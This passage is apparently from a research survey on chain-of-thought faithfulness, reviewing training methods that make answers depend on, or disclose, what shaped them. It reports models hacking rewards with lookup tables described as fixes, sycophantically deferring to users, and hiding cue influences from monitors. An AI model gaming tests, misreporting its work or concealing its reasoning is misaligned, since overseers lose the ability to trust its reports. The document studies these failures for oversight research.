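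The model can also depart from the sub-answers when it combines them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a TruthfulQA question about when to watch out for vampires. According to the sub-answers, vampires do not exist, are active at night, are affected by the phase of the moon, and should be watched for during a new moon. The model then chose "in dark places", although the sub-answers more clearly supported two other options, "at night" and the statement that vampires aren't real. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that sub-answers sometimes supported several options and that the model didn't explain its choice. The user's suggestion still lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, and some of its influence may have entered at this stage, since the model receives the original question again.

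Moral and social questions can be forced into a formal structure, but the model then makes the judgement when it writes the rules. For the dinner-party question, it could write a rule that a guest is rude if he leaves without thanking the host and has no emergency. A solver would correctly apply this rule to the colleague with the babysitter and return "not rude". But the disputed question is whether an emergency excuses him, and the model decided that when it wrote the rule. The solver guarantees that the answer follows from the rule, but this would not show whether the user's hint led the model to include the exception.

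Replies and stories fit even less well. A message consoling a friend depends on who the friend is and on their history with the writer. Splitting a question into separate sub-questions lost this kind of context in the tests of users' views. A writer can divide a story into scenes, but scenes written in isolation won't share a tone or pick up each other's details, and another writer would divide the story differently. Senatorov and colleagues acknowledge that graphs may not suit open-ended or qualitative reasoning. No fixed rule turns a plan into a story, so a test like the one in *Breaking the Chain* has no correct result to compare with what the model writes after the plan is edited.

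## Training the answer to depend on the reasoning

Developers can train a model to base its answer on its written reasoning, whereas structured prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. Some methods show the model the same question with different chains of thought and train it to change its answer to match the chain. Others alter reinforcement learning so that the model is less likely to learn to answer from the question alone.

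### Learning from counterfactual chains

Paul, West and colleagues (2024) introduced an early example, FRODO, in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They had found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given a counterfactual chain, one that supports a different answer. In FRODO, one small model writes the chain, and another reads the question and the chain and gives the answer.

The team had a larger language model produce correct, counterfactual and irrelevant reasoning chains for each question. They fine-tuned the writing model on the correct ones, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text in each pair relative to the other.

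The answering model also learns from counterfactual chains. Suppose the question is whether a pear would sink in water. After a chain that calls pears less dense than water, the model should answer "no". After a chain that calls them denser, it should answer "yes", although this is false. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- **Standard loss**: −log P(correct answer | question, correct chain).
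- **Counterfactual loss**: −log P(other answer | question, counterfactual chain).
- **Ranking loss**: a penalty that shrinks as the correct answer's score after the correct chain rises above its score after the counterfactual chain.

A model that ignored the chain would give the same answer in both cases, so it could not make both of the first two losses small.

Paul and colleagues tested FRODO on four soft-reasoning datasets. The table compares its accuracy with that of models fine-tuned on the correct chains alone.

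| Dataset | Content | T5 3B, fine-tuned (%) | T5 3B, FRODO (%) | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned (%) | Mistral 7B, FRODO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 65.1 | 82.1 | 78.2 | 81.9 |
| QuaRel | How one everyday quantity affects another | 84.2 | 93.5 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 73.3 | 80.1 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| QASC | School science that combines two facts | 72.0 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 72.3 |

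Reliance on the reasoning increased less than accuracy. The team measured reliance by how far accuracy fell when GPT-4 supplied a counterfactual chain. This drop grew from 32.2 to 39.9 points on StrategyQA and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel. Some of the increase may reflect accuracy alone, because a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose. The counterfactual training loss did contribute, since without it the drops were only 34.6 and 28.7 points.

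Paul and colleagues also noticed that the training chains for multiple-choice questions often contained the answer, and that the ordinary fine-tuned model learned to copy it. Such a model relies on the chain but not on the argument in it. FRODO also doesn't control how the writing model produces the chain. That model could choose an answer first and then justify it, and the answering model would follow the justification.

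### Penalising an answer that survives a broken step

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, break a few steps instead of replacing the whole chain. For each training question X, their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a chain T and an answer Y.
2. A small editor model makes one to three changes to the chain, such as swapping a plus sign for a minus sign, which gives T′.
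3. An automatic checker confirms that T was valid and T′ is not. If either check fails, the question counts only towards the ordinary loss.
4. The training program compares the model's answer probabilities after T and after T′, and lowers the loss if they differ.

The full loss is the ordinary loss for wrong answers minus λ · D(P(Y | T, X) ‖ P(Y | T′, X)), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ is usually 0.5. A model whose answer stays the same after the edit gets no reduction in loss.

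In one test problem, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. The chain ends with 20 − 8 = 12, which the researchers changed to 20 + 8 = 12. A model with standard fine-tuning still answered 12, while the model trained with the new loss answered 28.

Akter and colleagues take the first response as evidence that the standard model did not use its calculation. But in the edited line, Jessie still has 12 dollars left, so a model that copied the final number would also answer 12. Some of the low scores for standard fine-tuning may come from edits like this.

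The table gives the share of correctly answered questions where an edit changed the answer. The main experiments used Llama 2 13B.

| Dataset | Content | Standard fine-tuning (%) | With the new loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 22.4 | 85.1 |
| ProofWriter | Deduction from stated facts and rules | 19.8 | 82.3 |
| MBPP | Short programming problems | 18.5 | 79.2 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 25.1 | 84.6 |
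| PubMedQA | Questions about biomedical research | 28.7 | 67.3 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions, with retrieved passages | 18.3 | 34.9 |
| PersonaChat | Conversation | 28.4 | 41.7 |
| ROCStories | Short everyday stories | 24.1 | 36.8 |

Accuracy fell by less than one point on GSM8K, ProofWriter and HotpotQA. The training had an effect of about 60 points on the three symbolic tasks and about 13 points on conversation and stories.

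The effect was as large on HotpotQA as in mathematics, even though HotpotQA's questions are in ordinary language, so the results don't divide simply by subject. The questions often connect two documents through a shared person or place, and the editor learned to replace that link. The method needs an identifiable part of the text that the answer depends on.

In symbolic text, these parts are operators, such as plus signs and logical rules. Akter and colleagues had to choose substitutes for conversation, including "happy", "by the way" and "I agree". For stories they used words such as "then", "because" and "wanted to". Changing "by the way" will rarely make a reply wrong, and conversations were checked using a language model's consistency score, which is much less certain than an arithmetic check. The revised version of the paper, retitled *Causal Consistency Regularization*, recommends the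 method for mathematics, formal logic and code, where operators are well defined and verifiable.

Another weakness is that the loss rewards any change of answer. If the model was nearly certain of 12 before the edit, the divergence depends almost entirely on how far the probability of 12 falls, so switching to 5 would reduce the loss about as much as switching to 28. The reported score also counts any change, whereas each edit in Xin's box task had one right result. Still, the trained models did not react to every edit. On PubMedQA, they kept their answers after harmless rewording 86% of the time, compared with 66% after standard fine-tuning.

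These effects are very large and need independent replication. Akter and colleagues also give some inconsistent figures. The gain on HotpotQA is 60.6 points in their introduction and 59.5 in their main results, and the score for standard fine-tuning is 25.1% in one table and 28.1% in another.

### Measuring whether the answer draws on the prompt or the chain

To avoid needing a planted hint or a list of operators, Jia and colleagues based their measures on their conditions of sufficiency, completeness and necessity. For sufficiency, they gave the chain to an outside model and recorded its uncertainty about the answer. For completeness and necessity, they used masking and gradients.

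Masking blocks attention, which a transformer uses to bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. The researchers block the answer's attention to the prompt or to the chain and measure how much the answer probabilities change. A small change after blocking the prompt suggests that the chain is complete, while a large change after blocking the chain suggests that it is necessary.

The gradient measures estimate how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in each token's numerical representation. Suppose these sensitivities add up to 6 over the prompt, 12 over the chain and 2 over the answer. The prompt's share is then 6/20, or 0.3, and the chain's share is 12/20, or 0.6. A lower prompt share and a higher chain share count as more faithful. Because the sensitivities are summed over tokens, a chain can also gain a larger share by becoming longer.

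To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model GPQA questions with hints, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each chain mentioned the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's chains did so in 89.4% of cases and the distilled model's in 54.3%. The outside model's uncertainty and both gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B higher. The measure based on blocking the chain ranked the distilled model higher, and Jia and colleagues conclude that it is unreliable on its own.

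That conclusion doesn't follow, because the test validated a measure of reliance by comparing it with how often models disclosed the hint. The distilled model may have relied more on its chain of thought while disclosing the hint less often, as some distilled models did in the experiments of Lewis-Lim and colleagues. With only two models, a measure also has a 50% chance of ranking them in the expected order by luck.

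A better reason to distrust the masking measures is that the divergence can depend on tiny probabilities when a model is almost certain of its answer. In a model trained to repair code, the masking measure for the prompt varied irregularly with the model's uncertainty, while the gradient measure varied much more smoothly.

### Four changes to reinforcement learning

Jia and colleagues then tried to make models more faithful during reinforcement learning. They used GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. They left the sampled responses and their rewards alone, and changed only how the training program updates the model's weights:

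- **Update mask**: While computing the update, the program blocks the answer's attention to the prompt.
- **Gradient mask**: The model computes its answer as usual, but the learning signal cannot travel back through the answer's attention to the prompt. Training therefore doesn't directly strengthen that path.
- **Chain-only gradient**: Only the activations at the chain's tokens contribute directly to the changes in the weights.
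- **FACT**: The program adds a small disturbance to the prompt's internal representation, chosen to make the update harder, and trains the model to cope with it. This weakens shortcuts that depend on details of the prompt.

None of these changes forces information to pass through the words of the chain. The chain's tokens can still attend to the prompt, so their activations may carry information about a hint that the text leaves out. The answer can get that information by attending to those tokens, even under the update mask.

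#### Hinted arithmetic

The first experiment trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems with a professor's guess in the prompt. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could reach 75% accuracy by always repeating it. With standard training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but rarely mentioned them. All four changes made it mention them much more often, and the chain-only gradient also gave much higher accuracy on problems with a wrong guess.

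The researchers counted a mention whenever the guessed number appeared in the chain. This criterion is loose, because a chain that works out the right answer will contain the guessed number whenever the guess was right.

Their next test is more convincing. They altered the guessed number in either the prompt or the chain and measured how far each change shifted the answer probabilities. The score is (a − b) / (a + b), where a is the shift from altering the chain and b is the shift from altering the prompt. For example, a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 would give 0.5, so the chain mattered more. With standard training, the score became increasingly negative, but with the two masks and the chain-only gradient, it stayed near or above zero. FACT improved the score less consistently.

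#### Code repair

Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to fix faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. A model could cheat by writing a lookup table that returned the expected result for each visible test. All the 4-billion-parameter models learned to do this. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones.

The reasoning almost never showed the lookup table after standard training or the gradient mask, but it did much more often after the other three changes, most reliably with the chain-only gradient. A language model judge found the same pattern. Seeing the table helps a monitor, although the reasoning doesn't necessarily describe it honestly. In the examples Jia and colleagues print, the prompt forbids lookup tables, and the reasoning introduces each table as a corrected version of the program.

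#### Mathematics without hints in training

The last experiment is the best evidence that the effect carries over to new situations. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 other problems. They compared only standard training and the chain-only gradient, because both masks were too computationally demanding for long responses.

The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. With standard training, the chains became less likely to reveal the hint as training went on. With the chain-only gradient, about 90% of the chains that followed a hint eventually contained some sign of it, and the rate of explicit mentions held steady.

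Jia and colleagues trained models only on arithmetic, programming and mathematics, not on soft-reasoning or open-ended tasks. They used GPQA only to check the measures. The method could be tried more widely because it needs no operators, only a reward for the answer and a way to tell where the prompt, chain and answer begin. A commonsense dataset would meet both requirements. A story would be harder, since a writer has good reason to keep looking back at the request, and a plan would have to restate every detail that mattered.

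### Preference pairs and rewards

FRODO uses DPO, while Jia and colleagues use GRPO, and the two algorithms give developers different kinds of control. With DPO, developers supply the pairs, so they can specify that an answer that follows an altered chain is better than one that ignores it. GRPO trains the model on its own attempts. If the reward depends only on correctness, a correct answer taken from a hint gets the same reward as one the model worked out.

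This may explain why standard GRPO increased dependence on the hint in the arithmetic experiment. But training on preferences doesn't ensure that the answer relies on the reasoning either. When Somov and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers that followed edited structures, it improved on marking but not on fact-checking. In FRODO, DPO trains only the model that writes the chain, while separate losses train the answering model to follow it. These experiments use different models, tasks and measures, so they can't establish which algorithm is better for faithfulness.

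Other researchers change the reward. According to Jia and colleagues, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability through Information Theory* (Anwar et al., 2026) trains models to improve the accuracy of a monitor that reads the chain. This approach aims more directly at disclosure than at reliance, and it requires a monitor during training. Jia and colleagues expect that such rewards could be combined with their own changes to the update.

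### Whether a model should follow a wrong step

Methods that use altered chains count an unchanged answer as a failure, but resisting a mistake can be the better response. When Paul and colleagues replaced the chain on school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 56 points and GPT-4's by 21. GPT-4 often judged the inserted steps to be wrong and wrote correct ones. By this measure, GPT-4 relied on its chain less than ChatGPT did in mathematics, but most users would prefer a model that catches errors. On StrategyQA the order was reversed, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 15 points and GPT-4's by 40.

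For Jessie's crayons, a model that reads "20 + 8" could answer 28 or answer 12 without comment. It could also write that she spent the money, so the sign should be a minus, and then answer 12. This last response is the most useful because it is correct and the reader can see why. The training methods of Paul and of Akter and colleagues compute the answer immediately after the altered chain, so the model cannot write a correction first. They might therefore teach a model to follow its own mistakes, although the small changes in accuracy suggest that this did little harm on ordinary test questions. A fairer test would let the model continue writing and accept either an answer that follows the edit or an explicit correction.

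Making the answer depend on the reasoning also doesn't ensure that the reasoning discloses everything that influenced the answer. A model could pass these tests with the dinner-party chain about the babysitter, because deleting the excuse would change the answer, and still never mention the user's remark.

The experiments by Jia and colleagues improved disclosure, but they used influences that are hard to disguise. If a professor's guess of 42 affects the answer through the words of the chain, those words will probably include 42. A lookup table is just as easy to recognise. But if the remark "It seemed fine to me" leads the chain to offer an excuse about a babysitter, the excuse shows no trace of the remark. Training the answer to depend on the chain may therefore reveal less about hidden influences in social judgement than in arithmetic.

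### Wrong steps in everyday arguments

In arithmetic, changing a plus to a minus makes a step wrong and determines what should follow. The dinner-party chain has no equivalent. A researcher might make the following edits:

| Edit | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|
| "His babysitter had just called" becomes "nobody had called" | The facts change and the excuse disappears, so "rude" becomes more plausible. |
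| "Guests normally thank the host" becomes "guests rarely thank the host" | The step is now false, but it supports "not rude" even more strongly. |
| "An emergency excuses him" becomes "an emergency does not excuse him" | The step is a moral judgement that some readers would accept. |

A loss that rewards any change of answer would be wrong for the second edit and debatable for the third. It would also be wrong for the first if the chain gave another good excuse, as everyday arguments often do. Even in structured tasks, Akter and colleagues found redundant reasoning in 5% of GSM8K cases and 7% of HotpotQA cases, and their training was much less effective in those cases.

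FRODO avoids the problem by replacing the whole chain with an argument for another answer, so nobody has to decide whether a single step is wrong. But the replacement may state the other answer, which the model can then copy. A researcher could remove such statements and ask people how likely each verdict seems given the remaining argument. If an edit lowered their average confidence in "not rude" from 80% to 55%, training could aim for a similar shift in the model's probabilities. The model would then learn how much those readers think a reason should count, instead of learning to reverse its answer whenever a step changes.

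## Training the reasoning to report what moved the answer

Developers can deal with hidden influences directly in two ways. In the dinner-party example, they could train the model to answer "rude" with or without the user's remark, which removes the influence and leaves nothing to disclose. Or they could leave the answers alone and train the model to write that the remark changed its answer to "not rude".

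Researchers describe both removing an influence on a model's answer and reporting it as improving faithfulness. Removing it helps someone who wants an independent opinion about manners, but reporting it helps a monitor more, because developers can't find and remove every influence in advance.

### Removing the influence

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, took the first approach with GPT-3.5. They had the model answer each question without a cue, then added a remark in which the user suggested a randomly chosen option. They fine-tuned the model to respond to the new prompt with its original chain and answer. The method needs no answer key, because the model's own uncued reasoning is the target. The suggestion was sometimes correct, so that the model would learn to ignore it rather than avoid whatever the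 user suggested.

The team trained on this one kind of cue and tested on nine, mostly with datasets not used in training. The table shows how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?" and the order of responses, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model had the same amount of fine-tuning, but on its own responses to ordinary prompts.

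| Influence | Before training (%) | Control (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the cue used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A worked example has the wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares mark the answers in worked examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses that the model compares | 51 | 48 | 49 |
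| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training cut the influence of the user's suggestion by 86% and of the other cues by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control. It hardly reduced the influence of the order of responses. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no specific text the model could learn to ignore.

The training did not make the model disclose the influence of cues more often. The team read 1,040 responses that followed a cue, and for most cues no chain mentioned that influence. When the user had suggested an answer, 4% of the original model's chains said this had influenced the response, and none of the trained model's did. The trained model follows cues less often, but a reader still can't tell from its reasoning when it does.

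### Admitting the influence

A model may also learn to follow a cue again if later training rewards this. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches under such training. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B with the method of Chua and colleagues, and another to admit when a cue had changed its answer, a method they call verbalisation fine-tuning.

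To build the training examples, they asked the model each question with and without a cue. If the model switched to the cued answer but its reasoning didn't acknowledge the cue's influence, Claude 4 Sonnet lightly edited the reasoning from the uncued question so that it gave the cue as the reason for the cued answer. If the cue made no difference, they trained the model to repeat its uncued reasoning.

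In one example, a state bans its agencies from buying from companies that trade with Cuba. Without a cue, the model concluded that the law was unconstitutional. When given a cue that it had earlier chosen option B, it switched to B, which was that the law was valid. In the edited chain, the model notes its earlier response, writes that it is "drawn to consider" B, and finally attributes its conclusion to the earlier response.

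The fine-tuning used only two cues, black squares and a supposed earlier answer. All the models then went through reinforcement learning on seven cues, which in 90% of the prompts rewarded the wrong answer that the cue pointed to. The main measure is the share of all responses that follow a cue without disclosing it, which equals (1 − disclosure rate) × influence rate. The table gives averages for the five cues not used in fine-tuning.

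| Training before reinforcement learning | Disclosure rate, before → after (%) | Undisclosed influence, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 → 11 | 9 → 88 |
| Removing the influence | 4 → 1 | 2.5 → 99 |
| Admitting the influence | 43 → 94 | 6 → 6 |

After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time. Removing the cues' influence had worked better at first, but the benefit disappeared because the reward favoured following them. The reward did not discourage disclosure, since a chain that reads "the professor favours A, so I'll answer A" gets the same reward as one that invents an argument for A. The results are consistent with what Turpin and colleagues had expected, that reinforcement learning would strengthen such admissions if fine-tuning made them common.

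The 94% figure overstates how well the fine-tuning transferred to new cues. Fine-tuning alone raised disclosure of those cues from 8% to 43%, and the rest of the increase came during further training on the same cues. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 73% to 70%.

The edited chains are accurate about whether the cue changed the answer, but Claude made up the account of how the cue changed it. Nothing in the experiment shows that the model first noticed its earlier response and was then drawn towards B. Some admissions may also be false, because a few answers probably switched by chance.

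### Rewarding chains that let a reader predict the model

A training method should also discourage a model from blaming cues that had no effect. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this by rewarding chains that let a reader predict the model's answer to a changed question. Their method has five steps:

1. They pair each question with a changed version. In the cue experiments, the original question contains a cue and the changed version leaves it out. In other experiments, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".
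2. The model answers both questions.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the original question, the chain, the answer and the changed question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed question. The chain counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If it is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chain, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. When a cue changed the answer, the rewritten chain first argues for the uncued answer, then states that the model will change its answer because of the cue. When the cue had no effect, the chain states that as well.
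5. The model trains on the successful chains as good examples and the failed ones as bad examples. The cycle then repeats, for up to six rounds.

The loss for one question x is −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x)), where r⁺ and y⁺ are the good example's chain and answer, r⁻ and y⁻ are the bad example's, and λ is 0.4. (The full formula adds a tiny constant inside the second logarithm to avoid log 0.) The weight R is larger when a simulator that sees the chain is right and one that sees only the answer is wrong, or the reverse.

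Suppose R is 5 and the model gives the good example a probability of 0.1 and the bad one 0.5. Real chains are far less probable, but the loss is calculated the same way. With natural logarithms, the loss is 5 × (2.30 + 0.4 × 0.69), or about 12.9. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls to 5 × (0.69 + 0.4 × 0.11), or about 3.7.

A chain is most useful to the simulator when the cue changed the answer, so a large weight R also rewards the model for letting cues change its answers. Hase and Potts chose R = 5 because it kept how often cues changed answers roughly constant in the larger models.

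#### Measuring disclosure with G-mean

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a monitor detects influence. If a cue changes 20% of answers, a monitor that always reports "no influence" is right 80% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore use G-mean, which is √(recall × (1 − false positive rate)). Recall is the share of influenced answers the monitor detects, and the false positive rate is the share of uninfluenced answers it wrongly flags. A monitor that always reports "no influence" has a recall of zero, so its G-mean is zero.

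They trained gpt-oss-120b on four datasets, each reduced to two options per question:

- SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether a man with a backpack who is looking at white objects on the ground must be hiking.
- Two parts of the ETHICS dataset cover everyday moral judgement and whether a reason justifies an action.
- The fourth contains legal questions from MMLU-Pro.

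With cues similar to those in training, G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on the four datasets. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the chains. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false positives below 3%. If the false-positive rate were 3% at both recall levels, G-mean would rise by 58 points, from √(0.12 × 0.97) ≈ 0.34 to √(0.87 × 0.97) ≈ 0.92. That is more than the paper reports for any of these datasets, so the recall figures and the reported G-means can't describe the same averages. Both sets of figures show a large increase in disclosure.

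The gains also carried over to new subjects. After training on cued MMLU questions, the smaller gpt-oss-20b improved from 55% to 90% on school science, from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions and from 36% to 64% on everyday moral questions. Training for disclosure is easier to apply to moral questions than Akter and colleagues' training for reliance. It requires only a second version of the question and a check on whether the answer changes, so nobody has to decide which step of an argument is wrong.

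#### The last doughnut

One of the moral questions comes from a woman whose husband said he would eat the last doughnut in the morning. She ate it first, then teased him when he looked disappointed, and he got angry. She asks whether she was wrong. The prompt also includes the line "I think the answer is no, but what do you think?" The model answers "yes" without that line and "no" with it.

Before training, the chain describes the act as minor and possibly rude, but not morally unacceptable, and does not mention the user's opinion as a reason. After training, the chain describes the act as "clearly inconsiderate" and includes an argument that people would typically judge it unacceptable, followed by a statement that the model would answer "yes". The next line is "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and the final answer is "no". A simulator can now predict that, without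 the user's remark, the model would answer "yes".

The user gets the same flattering answer as before, but can now see why. The new chain closely follows the pattern that the researchers specified for rewriting, so it is unclear whether it describes what the model was already doing or a new procedure the model has learned, in which it answers the question independently and then defers to the user. Researchers could test for the new procedure by deleting the sentence about adjusting the response and checking whether the answer becomes "yes".

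### Prompting and reinforcement learning as alternatives

Asking a model for faithful reasoning takes far fewer resources than training it. Hase and Potts tried four instructions with Qwen3-235B on MMLU questions with cues. In the first two, they asked for general principles or for an exhaustive account. In the third, they quoted Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness and told the model to meet it and leave out nothing important. In the fourth, they asked for reasoning that would help a simulator predict the model's answer to a changed question. The fourth worked best and raised G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. The model can therefore disclose some influences without training if it is told what the reader needs to predict.

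The researchers couldn't use these prompts with gpt-oss-120b because instructions hardly change its style of reasoning. They raised its reasoning effort instead, but this did not reliably improve disclosure.

They also tried reinforcement learning without rewriting. The model wrote eight chains for each question, and training used the same reward. This took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78%, while training with rewritten chains took two. On cues left out of training, it levelled off at about 67%, compared with 81% for rewriting. The chains also grew from 137 to 187 words on average, while rewriting barely changed their length.

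This is probably because reinforcement learning can reward an admission only after the model produces one. If a model almost never admits to following a professor, eight attempts may contain no good example. The rewriting step can supply one for nearly every cued question.

Hase and Potts report that their method also outperformed verbalisation fine-tuning, raising G-mean on MMLU by 27 points compared with 5. This is consistent with the results of Turpin and colleagues, whose model gained most during the reinforcement learning that followed verbalisation fine-tuning. Because Hase and Potts were testing their own method, the comparison needs independent replication.

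### Where the gains stop

The improvement was much smaller, about 2 points of simulator accuracy, when the changed question did more than remove a cue. To isolate the chain's contribution, Hase and Potts subtracted the accuracy of a simulator that saw only the answers. This contribution rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3.0 on the questions about justification. On everyday moral judgement and law, the simulator that saw no chain improved too, because the model's answers had become steadier and easier to guess. The chains there had not become more informative. On MMLU, neither simulator improved.

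In one case where training worked, a parent says they stopped taking their son camping because he learned to swim. The model judges this reason unjustified. It gives the same verdict when the reason is that he can't swim, but its original chain didn't indicate this, and the simulator guessed wrong. After training, the chain added the general principle that a child who can't swim could still go camping, which allowed the simulator to predict the second answer.

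The model often can't predict which principle the reader will need. In another experiment, the researchers moved the cue to the changed question, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. Its chains mentioned a cue, but the model apparently guessed which one from those it had met in training. The problem is larger for everyday questions, because a chain can't cover every change that might matter. A different host, a different excuse or a longer friendship might each change a verdict about the dinner party.

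Disclosure also remained poor for cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". These changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as persuasive cues did (18% versus 22% of the time). Training raised G-mean from 34% to 72% for persuasive cues but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading ones. The model learned the dissuading training examples perfectly but still failed on new questions. Hase and Potts mention that language models have long had difficulty with negation, which may partly explain the failure.

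They also saw no transfer between the two kinds of training. A model trained to disclose cues was no better at explaining its answers to related questions, and vice versa. If training had taught the model a general ability to observe its own decisions, some transfer would be expected.

### Describing behaviour across many questions

Besides explaining a single answer in its chain of thought, a model could describe how it decides in general. Hase and Potts report that Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to report the preferences behind a series of choices, such as those between imaginary flats. If a model's choices show that it gives floor space a weight of 0.7 and distance from the centre a weight of 0.3, an accurate description would include roughly those weights, and a reader could use them to predict the model's next choice.

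This approach requires researchers to know the true weights. That is feasible for flats described by a few numerical features, but a judgement about rudeness has no agreed list of features to weigh. Hase and Potts avoid this requirement by checking only whether a reader can predict the model's behaviour.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that all these methods pursue self-consistency, meaning that a model's responses to related inputs fit together. They score a pair of responses with a function φ, which is 0 if the pair is consistent and −1 if it isn't. Removing an influence and disclosing it correspond to different choices of φ. The first compares the two answers with each other, and the second compares the model's description of its behaviour with the behaviour itself. Applied to the dinner party, the scores would be as follows:

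| Response with the hint | Answer without the hint | Score for removing influence | Score for disclosing influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not rude"; chain omits the hint | "Rude" | −1 | −1 |
| "Not rude"; chain says the hint changed the answer | "Rude" | −1 | 0 |
| "Rude"; chain omits the hint | "Rude" | 0 | 0 |
| "Not rude"; chain says the hint changed the answer | "Not rude" | 0 | −1 |

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well without being useful, since one that answers "it depends" to every question would never contradict itself. They recommend combining consistency training with a reward for helpful answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour. They also accept that consistent explanations don't guarantee honesty, and cite evidence that consistency training can increase sycophancy in some specially built models.

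Their framework also shows why a high score is ambiguous. The model's description of its behaviour may have become more accurate, or its behaviour may have changed to match the description. In the doughnut example, the model may have learned to defer in the way its new chain describes. A monitor could still use that chain, but the chain would not show that the model had access to whatever made it answer "no" before.

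### Self-knowledge or a lesson about cues

A model could learn to disclose cues without learning anything about itself. It might learn that cues such as professors and answer keys usually influence language models, and report that influence whenever one appears. The low false positive rate on SNLI rules out the simplest version of this, because a model that always reported influence would often be wrong. But hints change answers mostly on hard questions, so a model might still follow a subtler rule and report influence whenever a hint accompanies a hard question.

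To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases where the model's behaviour differs from what its training examples describe. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) created such cases in *Introspective Coupling*. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without a cue, then trained it to say, as a separate task, how its answer would change if the cue were removed. The training responses always described the original model, but training slightly changed the model's behaviour, so some of those responses became out of date. For those questions, a model that had only learned from the examples would repeat the outdated description, while a model reporting its own behaviour would describe what it now did.

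The researchers tested the model on following hints in MMLU questions, judging personal conflicts from Reddit and refusing requests. For the personal conflicts, the cue was an instruction that framed the story as a post about someone else. For refusals, the cue was a role for the user, such as a certified sex education teacher. When the model's current behaviour differed from the training examples, its descriptions matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for personal conflicts and 63% for refusals.

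The result depended on also training the model to keep its ordinary answers close to the original ones. Without this, the model's behaviour changed much more, and its descriptions matched the original model better than the current one. Training a model only to explain itself may therefore produce descriptions of its earlier behaviour. In another test, the descriptions followed current behaviour when at least 70% of the training examples agreed with it, and became unreliable at 60% or less.

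Guo and colleagues also tested whether another model could describe the first model's behaviour as well as the first model could. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the first model's answers and correct descriptions of them. The copy correctly predicted the first model's behaviour on hints 78.5% of the time, while the first model described itself correctly about 88% of the time. The difference suggests that the first model uses some information about itself that the copy lacks. Because the copy began as the same model, it might succeed by describing its own similar behaviour, so its high score doesn't show that the rest of the first model's accuracy comes from general knowledge about cues.

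The results on invented questions are harder to explain by general knowledge. The team taught the model answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary things, with and without hints, but gave it no descriptions of how the hints affected those answers. The model still described its behaviour on these questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A second model, which had learned to describe hints but had never seen the invented questions, predicted the first model's behaviour no better than chance.

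The model's activations also give evidence of self-knowledge, because the trained model seems to use some of the same computation to answer a question and to describe how it would answer. The researchers copied activations between prompts that led to different answers, one layer and token position at a time. In the trained model, changes that shifted the answer usually shifted the description in the same direction (r = 0.89). The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the constraint on its answers and 0.20 in the original model.

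These results favour self-knowledge over a general lesson about cues, but the experiment was narrow. Guo and colleagues trained each model on a single kind of cue, and the descriptions followed a fixed template. They also asked the models to predict behaviour rather than explain how the cue had its effect. Above all, the model answered a separate question without writing a chain of thought, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained to admit cues in its chain of thought is reporting on itself.

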